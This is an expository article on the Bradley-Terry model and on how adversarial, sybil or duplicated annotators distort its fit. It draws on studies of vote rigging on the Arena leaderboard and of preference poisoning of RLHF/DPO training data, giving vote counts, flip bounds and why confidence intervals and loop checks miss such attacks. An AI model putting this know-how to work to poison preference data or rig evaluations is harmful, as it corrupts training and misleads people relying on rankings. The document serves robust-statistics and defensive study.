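# Robust alternatives to maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry aggregation when annotators are adversarial or duplicated

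## The Bradley-Terry model and its maximum-likelihood fit

The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons between pairs of items into a score for each item. It is useful when people find it easier to pick the better of two items than to score either one, as in wine tasting, grading school essays and, more recently, judging the answers of AI language models. AI developers use it to train models on human preferences, and public leaderboards use it to rank models by their visitors' votes. The usual way of fitting it, maximum likelihood, treats all votes alike, regardless of who cast them. This works well when every vote is a separate and honest judgement. But one person may vote through several accounts, and some annotators' votes may be copies of others', so that a few people's opinions are counted many times. Robust alternatives are fitting methods that limit the damage such votes can do, though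 they are usually less precise when all the votes are honest.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who developed it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952. The Elo rating system used in chess is closely related to the model.

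### The model and its score equations

Each item i has a score s_i, which may be any real number. The probability that i beats j in a single comparison depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. Raising e to the power of the gap between two scores gives the odds that the higher-scoring item wins. A gap of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives odds of two to one, so the higher-scoring item wins two comparisons out of three. With a gap of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, it wins four out of five. Since only gaps matter, adding the same constant to every score leaves the win probabilities unchanged. Statisticians therefore fix the scores by convention, either making them sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero.

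To fit the model, one asks which scores would have made the observed votes most probable. Let w_ij be the number of votes for i over j, and n_ij = w_ij + w_ji the number of votes on that pair. If the votes are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of the product is

ℓ(s) = Σ over pairs i < j of [ w_ij ln σ(s_i − s_j) + w_ji ln σ(s_j − s_i) ].

The maximum-likelihood fit is the set of scores at which ℓ is largest. At that point the slope of ℓ in every direction is zero. The slope of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so each vote that i wins adds 1 − p to the slope in s_i, where p is the probability the model gave to that win, and each vote that i loses subtracts p. Adding these up over all of i's opponents and setting the result to zero gives the score equations, one for each item:

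Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij σ(s_i − s_j).

On the left stands the number of comparisons that i won. On the right stands the number it should have won on average, given the fitted scores and the opponents it met. At the maximum the two agree for every item. Hamilton and colleagues call this condition the retrodictive criterion, and they note that it has an appeal of its own, apart from likelihood: it seems odd to claim, on the basis of the results alone, that an item ought to have won more often than it did. (They add that this overlooks the bias a small sample can bring.)

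A small data set makes the equations concrete. Nine honest annotators each compare items A and B ten times. A wins 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8 of the ten, which makes 60 wins for A and 30 for B. The score equation for A is 60 = 90 σ(s_A − s_B), so σ(s_A − s_B) = 2/3 and the fitted gap is

ln(60/30) = 0.693.

The estimated gap has a standard error of √(1/60 + 1/30) = 0.224. An approximate 95% interval for the gap is therefore 0.25 to 1.13, which corresponds to a win probability for A of 56% to 76%. Ninety votes are enough to establish that A is better, but the size of the gap is still quite uncertain.

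### Why annotator labels drop out

The calculation did not use the nine separate counts, and the fit never needs them. The log-likelihood is a sum over annotators, where each term has that annotator's win counts but the same scores. Adding the terms sums the counts for each pair, so the fit depends only on these totals and not on who cast each vote. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, accordingly start from a table of win counts per pair and need no other data. If A won 60 of 90 votes, the gap would be 0.693 and the standard error 0.224 whether ninety strangers cast one vote each or a single annotator cast all ninety.

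The fit doesn't use all the information in the table. Once the number of votes on each pair is fixed, the score equations depend on the votes only through each item's total wins, so those totals are a sufficient statistic. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of a tournament in which five teams each play every other once. One team's only win is against a joint leader and another's is against a team at the bottom of the standings, but both get the same Bradley-Terry score because each won one of its four matches.

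Two assumptions justify discarding the labels. One is that votes are independent given the scores. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) includes this assumption in its definition of a family of models that has the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. A person who votes on the same pair twice, or who always prefers the longer answer, violates the assumption. The standard error depends directly on independence, since its formula counts each vote as new evidence.

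The other assumption is that all annotators' votes come from one shared set of scores. If half the annotators preferred A two times out of three and the other half preferred B two times out of three, the pooled gap would be zero, which describes none of them. The nine-annotator data show no sign of such a split. If all nine share a gap of 0.693, chance alone should give their win counts a variance of about 2.2. The actual variance is 1.0, so the annotators agree, if anything, slightly more than expected.

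Real votes can conflict much more. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 language models, cast in 116 languages on Arena, a website that shows visitors two models' answers to their prompt and asks which is better. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and separate rankings to groups of votes, such as those in one language or language family. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but last of the 52 for Afro-Asiatic languages. Scores also spread out far more within language groups than in the ranking of all votes. Small groups can produce wide spreads by chance, and the analysis included groups with as few as fifty votes, so any single group's ranking may be unreliable. But the scores spread out much less when Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to random groups of votes. Chance alone does not easily explain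 this difference, which suggests that speakers of different languages want different things from a model.

Because the model gives each item a single score, it also requires that if i tends to beat j and j tends to beat k, then i tends to beat k by at least as wide a margin as either of those. It therefore cannot fit preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even when they come from one perfectly consistent voter. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) expresses this restriction as a count of free parameters. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n items, and the model describes them with n − 1 numbers. For 53 language models, it describes 1,378 probabilities with 52 numbers.

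### The comparison graph

With more than two items, it matters which pairs people have compared. The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that somebody has compared. Hamilton and colleagues give an example with three teams, F, G and H, in which each pair plays 15 matches. F beats G 10–5, G beats H 10–5 and F beats H 12–3. The graph is a triangle, and scores of 1.386 for F, 0.693 for G and 0 for H satisfy all the score equations exactly. For example, F has 22 wins, which equals its expected number under the model, 15 × 2/3 + 15 × 4/5 = 22.

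If we remove the matches between F and H, the graph becomes a chain from F through G to H, but the fitted scores do not change. F is still ahead of G by 0.693 and G ahead of H by 0.693, which puts F ahead of H by 1.386 even without direct matches between them. But this estimate is less certain than before. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of the gap between F and H is 0.77 on the chain and 0.50 on the triangle. Because only G now connects F and H, a vote between F and G also shifts F's lead over H. If we removed the matches between G and H too, no number of further votes between F and G would place H on the scale.

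Even when the comparison graph is connected, a finite fit may not exist. If H had lost all its matches, the likelihood would keep rising as H's score fell, and the fit would put H at minus infinity. Ford showed in 1957, in a result that Fang and colleagues restate, that a unique finite fit exists if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. For A and B, this means each must have beaten the other at least once. Large data sets usually meet this condition, but a single annotator's ten votes often do not, which is a problem for any method that fits scores to each annotator separately. The common remedy is to add a mild penalty on large scores, or equivalently a Gaussian prior. Fageot and colleagues prove that with such a prior, there is exactly one best set of scores for any set of votes.

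### Why maximum likelihood is the default

Part of the answer is convenience. The negative of ℓ is a convex function of the scores, so it has no false optima in which a computer could get stuck, and any software for logistic regression will find the fit. Zermelo's own algorithm still works. It uses the strengths π_i = e^(s_i) and replaces each one, over and over, by

π_i ← (total wins of i) / Σ_j [ n_ij / (π_i + π_j) ].

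Han and colleagues note that under Ford's condition the procedure reaches the maximum from any positive starting values, though it can be slow. With only A and B, it takes one step from strengths of 1 and 1, giving 60/45 and 30/45, which are in the ratio two to one.

The more important reason is statistical. An estimator's statistical efficiency is the smallest variance that any method could achieve on honest data, divided by the estimator's own variance. An estimator with an efficiency of 0.8 needs a quarter more votes than the best one to reach the same standard error. For the gap between A and B, the smallest attainable variance in large samples is 1/(n p(1 − p)), where n is the number of votes and p is the probability that A wins. With n = 90 and p = 2/3, this is 0.05, and its square root is 0.224, the standard error given earlier for the maximum-likelihood fit. The fit therefore has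 an efficiency of 1, at least in large samples.

With many items the claim is harder to prove, because the number of unknown scores grows with the data. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, proved it for sparse random comparison graphs, assuming the scores stay within a bounded range. They showed that no method can have a smaller total squared error in the limit than maximum likelihood, even by a constant factor. They compared it with the spectral estimator, which sets up a random walk that tends to move from losing items to winning ones and scores each item by the share of time the walk spends there. The spectral estimator converges at the optimal rate, but its limiting error is larger than that of maximum likelihood unless all the items are equally good. Maximum likelihood also had the smaller error in simulations with 1,000 to 5,000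 items, where each pair on the graph was compared once.

The proof assumes that each vote is an independent draw with the probability given by the scores, so it guarantees nothing about votes generated any other way. It is common in statistics for an estimator to be the best possible when the model is true and still go badly wrong when a tenth of the data is bad. Efficiency is therefore the right measure of how much accuracy a robust method loses when the model is true, but a poor guide to whether a robust method is needed.

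### Leaderboards and reward models

The model has two main uses in AI, which differ in what counts as an item. On a leaderboard, the items are language models, and each has one score. Arena's *FAQ* explains that Arena chose Bradley-Terry because it is well proven for pairwise comparisons, allows efficient computation of ratings that reflect all the votes, and extends easily to further features of an answer, such as its style. Moondra and colleagues report the scores on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A's lead of 0.693 over B is about 120 points.

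*Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that computes the leaderboard for Arena (formerly LMArena), does not require a voter column. Its introductory example loads three columns of data: the name of one model, the name of the other, and the winner.

Arena's fit departs from the plain likelihood in one respect. The site shows some models more often than others, particularly new and leading ones, and according to Arena's April 2026 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the regression reweights the votes to correct for this. The correction would be unnecessary if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly. In a variant of the three-team tournament, Hamilton and colleagues let H play six times as many matches with the same win rates, and the fitted scores do not change. Reweighting matters when no single set of scores fits all the pairs, because the fitted scores then depend on which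 pairs met most often. Such a scheme assigns weights to pairs of models, so two votes on the same pair count equally, whoever cast them.

The policy page also sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Against opponents of similar strength whose scores are already well known, 1,000 independent votes would give a standard error of about 0.063, or 11 points on the Elo scale. But 1,000 votes may come from far fewer than 1,000 people.

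Reward models are the other use. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, they need a function that scores any answer to any prompt, and they obtain it from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Here an item is a single answer, and a separate score for each would be hopeless. HH-RLHF, a public data set of human judgements on how helpful and harmless answers are, contains in Fang and colleagues' table about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers, two answers for every comparison. The comparison graph falls apart into tiny disconnected pieces. So developers replace the free scores by a function r, usually a neural network, which takes the prompt and the answer as its input:

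P(answer i beats answer j) = σ( r(prompt, answer i) − r(prompt, answer j) ).

They then choose the network's parameters to maximise the same likelihood. Because all prompts share one function, a vote on one prompt affects the predicted reward on others, including prompts that no annotator has seen. Unlike in the simple model, the problem is not convex in the fitted parameters, and an answer's observed wins need not equal its expected wins, since the network can't adjust each score separately. Relabelling the annotators still has no effect on the result, because the log-likelihood is a sum over votes with one reward function for everybody.

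### Votes, annotators and persons

A robust method has to distinguish votes, annotators and people, which terms like "users" and "raters" tend to conflate. A vote is one recorded answer about which of two items is better. An annotator, or account, is a source of votes as the data set records it. A person may control several accounts. The pooled fit counts votes. Remedies that weight, trim or remove annotators require a record of which account each vote came from. To treat people equally, they also require some information about which accounts belong to the same person, which is much harder to get.

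Data sets differ in how much of this information they preserve. The Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues studied have no voter identities. They note that one person may have cast several votes, but for simplicity they treat each vote as coming from a separate user. That is reasonable for their purpose, but nobody could weight annotators on such data. Tournesol, a platform whose contributors compare videos to decide which ones it should recommend more often, keeps votes attached to accounts because it fits scores to each user's comparisons separately, as Fageot and colleagues describe. Even there, one cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether two accounts belong to the same person.

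In the small example, the nine annotators are nine different people. If an attacker joins and votes ten times from each of four accounts, there are thirteen annotators, ten people and 130 votes. The pooled fit uses only the votes, not which annotator or person cast them.

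## How fake and repeated votes change the fit

Suppose the attacker's four accounts choose B every time. They add forty votes for B, so the totals go from 60–30 in A's favour to 60–70 against A. The fitted gap falls from 0.693 to

ln(60/70) = −0.154.

The fit now puts B ahead, although eight of the ten people chose A more often than B and a ninth chose each five times. One account would have cut the gap to 0.405, two would have cut it to 0.182, and three would have tied A and B at 60 votes each.

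The attack also makes the estimate look more precise. The standard error falls from 0.224 to 0.176 because its formula counts the forty votes as new evidence. The 95% interval for the gap is now −0.50 to 0.19, entirely below the interval of 0.25 to 1.13 from the honest votes.

If the attacker had cast all forty votes from one account, the totals and the fit would be the same. A limit of ten votes per account would then cut the forty votes to ten and bring the gap back up to 0.405, but it would do nothing against four accounts with ten votes each. Stopping those accounts requires either detecting that the same attacker controls them or using a method that can tolerate several bad accounts at once.

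### Five kinds of bad data

The mildest kind of bad vote is one flipped at random, as when an annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button, equally often whichever item they prefer. If each vote flips with probability e, A's chance of winning a vote changes from p to p + e(1 − 2p), which is closer to one half. With two items and plenty of votes, random flips shrink the gap but do not reverse it unless more than half the votes flip. Rankings of many closely matched items change more easily. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of the votes with coin tosses moved two language models by up to five ranks.

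Adversarially chosen votes do more damage than random errors because they all shift the fit in the same direction. If nine of the ninety honest votes flip at random, about six will be votes for A and three for B, so their effects partly cancel. An attacker would flip nine votes for A. Proofs about robust methods often assume the worst case, a Byzantine annotator, who may vote in any way, knows all the data and the method, and may collude with others.

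A visitor who enjoys a site may cast hundreds of votes without hostile intent, and the pooled fit will then reflect that visitor's taste far more than anyone else's. Sybils are several accounts controlled by one person or group. They get around any rule that treats all accounts equally, because the attacker can open more accounts.

Honest duplication means the data contain copies that nobody intended as an attack. For example, someone merges the same file twice, annotators copy from each other, or a developer runs near-identical AI judges under several names. If every vote in the small example appeared twice, the totals would be 120–60. The gap would still be 0.693, but the standard error would drop to 0.158 without any new evidence. If only some annotators' votes are duplicated, the estimate also moves towards those annotators' opinions.

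The categories overlap. Sybils usually cast adversarially chosen votes, but a person who forgot a password and opened a second account also has two. Applied to the nine honest annotators' votes, the five kinds have these effects:

| Bad data | Change to the honest votes | Votes for A–B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60–30 | 0.693 |
| Random flips | One vote in ten flips at random | 57–33 on average | 0.547 |
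| Adversarially chosen votes | An attacker turns nine votes for A into votes for B | 51–39 | 0.268 |
| One very active account | It casts forty votes for B | 60–70 | −0.154 |
| Sybils | Four accounts cast ten votes each for B | 60–70 | −0.154 |
| Honest duplication | Four extra copies of an annotator who chose A eight times out of ten | 92–38 | 0.884 |

### How far one vote moves the scores

The influence of a vote is how far an estimate moves when someone adds or removes that vote. At the fitted gap the log-likelihood has a slope of zero, and a new vote between A and B adds y − p to it, where y is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and p is the fitted probability that A wins. This difference is the vote's residual, and it is large when the vote is surprising. The gap then has to shift until the slope is zero again. Each unit of change in the gap changes the slope by about n p(1 − p), which is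 the information that the data contain about the gap. So one added vote moves the gap by about

(y − p) / (n p(1 − p)).

The honest data have information 90 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 20. One more vote for B moves the gap by −0.667/20 = −0.033, and one more vote for A moves it by 0.333/20 = 0.017. Refitting with the extra vote for B gives almost the same change, since ln(60/31) is 0.033 less than ln(60/30).

With more than two items, the information becomes a matrix. Fix one item's score at zero, and for each vote let x be a vector with 1 for the first item in the comparison, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. An added vote then moves the scores by about

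I⁻¹ x (y − p), where I = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ, summed over all votes in the data.

The inverse of the information matrix also gives the standard errors, so a vote between two items moves the gap between them by the vote's residual times the squared standard error of that gap. The least certain gaps are the easiest to move, and they usually involve items with few comparisons.

A vote between two items also changes their leads over other items. In the tournament of F, G and H, where each pair played 15 matches, one more win for G over F would cut F's lead over G by about 0.14 and its lead over H by 0.08. It would also increase G's lead over H by 0.06. If F and H had never met, the same win would cut F's lead over both G and H by 0.20.

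On a real leaderboard, a few extra votes can greatly change the score of a model that has little data. If a model has just reached Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes and has won half of them against opponents whose scores are well known, 100 extra votes in its favour raise its score by ln(600/500) = 0.18, or 32 Elo points. For a model with 50,000 votes, the same 100 votes raise the score by less than one point. Moondra and colleagues report that in early May 2026 only 50 points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth, so a shift of 32 points could move a new model past many others.

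### Breakdown point

A residual always lies between −1 and 1, so a single vote can't change the slope by more than one. An ordinary average lacks this protection, because one extreme number can shift it by any amount. But the effects of many votes on the Bradley-Terry fit add up. After m extra votes for B, the gap is ln(60/(30 + m)), which falls without limit as m grows.

Each additional vote from the attacker moves the gap less than the one before. The attacker's forty votes move it by −0.85, but would move it by −1.33 if each had as much influence as the first. As B's votes accumulate, the fitted probability that B wins rises, so the residuals shrink, and the growing data set makes the gap harder to move. Reaching a gap of −3 would take about 1,175 votes.

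An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can make its estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the pooled fit, it depends on whether one counts accounts or votes. If accounts can vote without limit, a single bad account can push the gap arbitrarily far, no matter how many honest accounts there are. The breakdown point by accounts is therefore one in ten with nine honest annotators and one in a thousand with 999, the lowest possible for any estimator with that many accounts.

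Counted in votes, the fit seems much sturdier. If a share ε of all votes comes from an attacker who always chooses B, and A wins a fraction p of the honest votes, then A wins (1 − ε)p of the total. The fitted gap stays finite for any ε below one. This is little comfort to anyone who wants to know which item is better, because the order reverses long before the gap becomes infinite. A and B tie when

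ε = 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 2/3 this is a quarter, the share that three accounts casting ten votes each would have in a total of 120. If A won only 51% of the honest votes, about 2% would be enough. The closer two items are, the smaller the share of votes needed to reverse their order, and the items at the top of a leaderboard are often very close.

An attacker can create a tie between A and B by adding thirty votes for B, removing thirty votes for A, or flipping fifteen votes from A to B. Flipping requires half as many votes because each flip takes a win from A and gives it to B. Researchers have studied all three kinds of change on real preference data.

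### Adding votes to a leaderboard

Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, which makes it harder to favour one deliberately. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a team from Google and four universities found that software could still recognise a chosen model from its answers about 95% of the time. Using about 1.7 million real votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, they simulated an attacker who voted only on comparisons that seemed to include the chosen model. They refitted the Bradley-Terry scores after every 1,000 simulated comparisons and counted the votes needed to change the model's rank. They ran the experiment offline, so it did not affect the public ranking.

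The team estimated that moving one of the top five models up or down one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Most of their detailed results agree, but raising the fourth model to third took 1,236 votes and lowering the third to fourth took 3,125. The third model already had 77,509 votes, four times as many as the fourth, so each new vote moved it less.

The fourth and fifth models show the effect of having fewer votes more clearly, because moving either one closes the same gap. Moving the fourth model, which had 19,307 votes, below the fifth took 163 votes, while moving the fifth, which had 47,703, above the fourth took 322. At the bottom of the table, where models had between about 2,400 and 5,000 votes each, moving a model one place took between 126 and 259 votes.

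These counts understate the attacker's work, because a given model appears in few of the comparisons the site offers. In the simulation, the attacker needed 35,000 comparisons to cast the 557 votes that pushed the leader into second place.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who also used those comparisons. They too worked offline, with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. When the attacker used only comparisons that included the chosen model, 20,000 simulated comparisons raised its rank by about four places on average. When the attacker voted on every comparison so as to raise the chosen model's rank, it rose about ten places. Even a model that never appeared in the fake votes rose five or six places. The same indirect effect let H gain on F in the three-team tournament, though the comparison graph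 here is much larger.

The two studies' figures look far apart, partly because they count different things. With 129 models drawn at random, each model would appear in only about 310 of 20,000 comparisons. An average rise of four places from that many relevant votes is in line with the other team's results for low-ranked models. The models that Min and colleagues promoted started at around 92nd place on average, so their results don't directly show what 20,000 votes could do near the top. They write in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but their main experiments use 20,000.

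In a test by Min and colleagues, honest votes arriving during an attack did little to offset it. When they added up to 100,000 real votes to the 20,000 fake ones, the promoted model lost only about one of the places it had gained. Honest votes dilute fake ones only in proportion to their number, and 100,000 was few compared with the votes already in the data set.

Both experiments are simulations. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but a careful attempt might go unnoticed.

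### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues study how few votes one would have to remove from the existing data to change the leader, with no attacker involved. Trying every small set of votes would take far too long, so they use the influence formula to pick the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, remove them, and fit the model again. The formula in their appendix mistakenly includes a factor of p(1 − p), but the refit is exact, so any change of leader it finds is real. The method can miss smaller sets that would also work, so the true minimum may be lower than the numbers they report.

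In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Its fitted score made it the favourite in both comparisons, so these losses lowered that score more than losses to a close rival would have. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

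Two bad votes would not usually change the leader. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. For every other data set they tested, it stayed the same in all 100. The result from two votes shows that the top two models were practically tied. Their order depended on a couple of odd votes, so it was not good evidence that one model was better than the other.

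Changing the leader required removing more votes on other data sets. It took 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena, where the prompts include images, and 61 of 24,469 on Search Arena, which compares models that search the web. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and the choice of questions explain why MT-bench required more removals. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and with fewer models the top two are less likely to have close scores.

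Reporting uncertainty helps somewhat. Under one ranking rule that Chatbot Arena has used, a model ranks below another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap, so several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 of the same 57,477 votes to change the group in first place, which is many more than two but still only about one vote in two thousand. Confidence intervals are designed to show how much the scores would vary if the votes were drawn again at random, so they do not account for someone deliberately choosing which votes to include.

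### Flipping votes in training data

Dishonest annotators can also corrupt training data. Developers often collect a fixed set of comparisons and train on it later, so an annotator may be unable to add comparisons but can still give wrong answers to the existing ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed such flipped answers for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The method's loss has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry likelihood. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model, where β is a constant the developer chooses.

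In the two-item fit, changing a vote for A into a vote for B changes its contribution to the slope from 1 − p to −p, a difference of exactly one for any p. Yang and colleagues prove the equivalent for log-linear models, which compute the probability of an answer from a fixed list of its features. Each flip shifts the gradient, the list of slopes in all the parameters, by an amount that does not depend on the model's current parameter values, and the shifts from several flips add up.

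From this they derive a minimum number of flips. Let g be the gradient of the unaltered loss at the parameters the attacker wants. If the features are scaled to a length of at most one, the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips to reach those parameters exactly. The same reasoning gives the number of flips needed to tie A and B. At a gap of zero, the fit expects 45 wins for A, but A has 60, so the slope is 15. Each flip lowers the slope by one, so a tie takes 15 flips.

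Because the loss is a sum over votes, g grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set if the new votes are similar to the existing ones. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the minimum number of flips about tenfold, but the minimum share of flipped votes stays about the same. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of comparisons an attacker must add also grows linearly with the original data. More data therefore protect against an attacker who can corrupt a fixed number of votes, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the annotators.

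An attack with fewer flips than the bound cannot succeed, and one with more may also fail, because the attacker can use only the comparisons already in the data, and these may not combine to give the desired shift. Deciding whether a successful set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. The assumption that each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount also fails for most neural networks, where the effect depends on the network's current parameters. The theory describes a simplified model of training, so it is less direct evidence about real language models than the leaderboard simulations are about real leaderboards.

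### What the leaderboard's operators have changed

The Google and university researchers told Chatbot Arena's operators about the problem in August 2024. They reported that the site already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and checks for malicious users, and that its operators were adding a login and a test to check that visitors were human. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced by a newer one, the operators said they were particularly concerned about sybil attacks and planned further statistical defences.

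The published changes since then concern votes and scores more than accounts. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site strengthened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025. It now keeps only a limited number of conversations for each prompt in the most frequent 0.5%, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. The repeated-prompt filter reduces both honest and dishonest repetition, but it works on the text of prompts and does not limit how many votes one person contributes.

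In the same month, the site improved the weighting that corrects for uneven pairings. Each vote now counts in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears. If one pair of models has 1,000 votes and another has ten, a vote on the rarer pair counts a hundred times as much. LMArena notes that this weighting makes scores more variable and confidence intervals wider.

Arena has also begun to show a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The range is a warning not to take a small lead seriously, so an attacker gains less from rising one or two places. But the intervals are still computed as if votes were independent, so fake votes can narrow them, as the four accounts did in the small example.

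The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not mention fake accounts. If a company tested a model on the site before its release, Arena must mark the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. This guards against relying on votes from the test period, but it does not address who casts the new ones. In its FAQ, Arena invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. It may well apply limits without publishing them, since a public description would help attackers. Under the older policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but under the current one it promises only a fraction of the site's data. The public votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed carry no voter identities, so outsiders cannot use them to check how much of a model's score comes from a few very active accounts.

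## What the votes alone can and cannot reveal

Some attacks would succeed even if the data set recorded which account cast each vote and the statistician had unlimited computing power. This is because two situations with different right answers can produce exactly the same votes, and no method can give the right answer in both.

### When half the annotators are false

Suppose an attacker adds nine accounts to the nine honest annotators, who chose A 60 times out of 90. The false accounts vote as the honest ones do, but with the items swapped, so they choose B two times out of three. Two explanations then fit the votes equally well. Either A is better by 0.693 and the accounts favouring B are false, or B is better by 0.693 and the accounts favouring A are false. A method that names A as the better item with probability q is right with probability q in the first case and 1 − q in the second,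 so it cannot be right more than half the time in both.

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) extends this argument to any number of items. F of the K annotators are Byzantine, and the rest vote according to one Bradley-Terry model. If F is at least K/2, no method can guarantee, for all true scores and with probability above one half, an error that shrinks to zero as the number of items grows.

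The proof needs only the case where exactly half the annotators are Byzantine, since any extra ones can give the same answer to every question, and the argument holds even if the method is designed to ignore them. Datar and colleagues choose two sets of strengths (the exponentials of the scores). In one set, half the items are b times as strong as the rest, and in the other set the halves are swapped. In the first case, the honest annotators vote according to one set and the Byzantine annotators according to the other. In the second case, the two groups swap sets. The votes have the same distribution in both cases, so if the method succeeded with probability above one half in each, some single estimate would have to be close to both sets of strengths. But the sets are too different for that, however many items there are. With b = 2, any estimate has a relative error of at least 32% for one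 of them.

Datar and colleagues give a method, based on removing suspicious annotators, that works for any fixed share of Byzantine annotators below one half. One half is also the exact limit in their setting. In the small example, four of the thirteen accounts is 31%, so the theorem does not rule out a remedy, even though the pooled fit already put B ahead.

But their method requires each annotator to compare an item with many others, and its error bound shrinks only as the number of those comparisons grows. If accounts vote only once, fewer attackers are enough to hide which item is better. Suppose 120 accounts cast one vote each and A and B tie at 60–60. This could happen if two-thirds of 90 honest accounts chose A and 30 attackers chose B, or if two-thirds of the honest accounts chose B and the attackers chose A. Attackers make up a quarter of the accounts in both cases, which is also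 the share at which the pooled fit reaches a tie. So with one vote per account on a single pair, no method can tolerate more attackers than the pooled fit does, and robust methods gain their advantage only when the same annotator votes several times.

### Corrupted pairs

The comparison graph sets a different limit, which concerns pairs of items rather than annotators. In Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues' *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020), each edge carries one number, the share of votes that one item won against the other. With unlimited votes, the share on an honest edge equals the true Bradley-Terry probability. The attacker can change the shares on some edges, delete edges or add new ones.

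A cut divides the items into two groups, and the edges that cross it are the comparisons between the groups. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the votes determine the true strengths uniquely if and only if honest edges outnumber corrupted ones across every cut. Ford's condition for a finite fit also applies to every cut, but it requires only that each group have at least one win over the other.

Their example has five items with strengths in the ratio 7 : 14 : 14 : 14 : 21. Item 5 is the best and item 1 the worst. The attacker wants to promote items 1 and 2, and changes only the three edges that connect them to the others:

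| Pair | True share won by the first item | Share after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Strengths in the ratio 14 : 28 : 8 : 8 : 12 fit all seven altered shares exactly. Item 2 is now first, and item 1 has risen from last place to second. The attacker has multiplied the odds in favour of items 1 and 2 by 3.5 on every edge that crosses the cut, and left the odds within each group unchanged.

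Checking the votes for contradictions does not reveal the attack. In a Bradley-Terry model, the odds around any loop of edges must multiply to 1, so a loop with a different product would prove that somebody had tampered with the data. After the attack, the odds are 1/2 for item 1 over item 2, 7/2 for item 2 over item 4 and 4/7 for item 4 over item 1, and their product is still 1. Any loop that leaves the promoted group must return to it, so the factor of 3.5 always cancels.

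Agarwal and colleagues show that the majority condition is necessary by again exchanging the roles of true and false data. If half the edges across a cut fit one set of strengths and half fit another, and all other edges fit both, the data can't identify the honest half. For sufficiency, suppose two different sets of strengths each fit a majority of edges across every cut. Group the items so that both sets agree on the strength ratios within each group. An edge between two groups can fit only one of the two sets, so they can't both fit a majority of the edges leaving a group, which contradicts the assumption.

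Some graphs fail the condition after very little corruption. In the five-item graph, items 2 and 5 have only two edges each, so changing one of them leaves a tie. More comparisons do not help if too few of them connect one part of the graph to another. Suppose 100 items are split into two groups of 50, with every pair compared within each group but each item compared with only one item in the other group. Only 50 of the graph's 2,500 edges then connect the groups. By corrupting 25 of those, 1% of the total, an attacker can make it impossible to tell how the two groups compare. Agarwal and colleagues found cuts in two real data sets, one on GIF images and one on YouTube videos, where a single corrupted edge breaks the condition.

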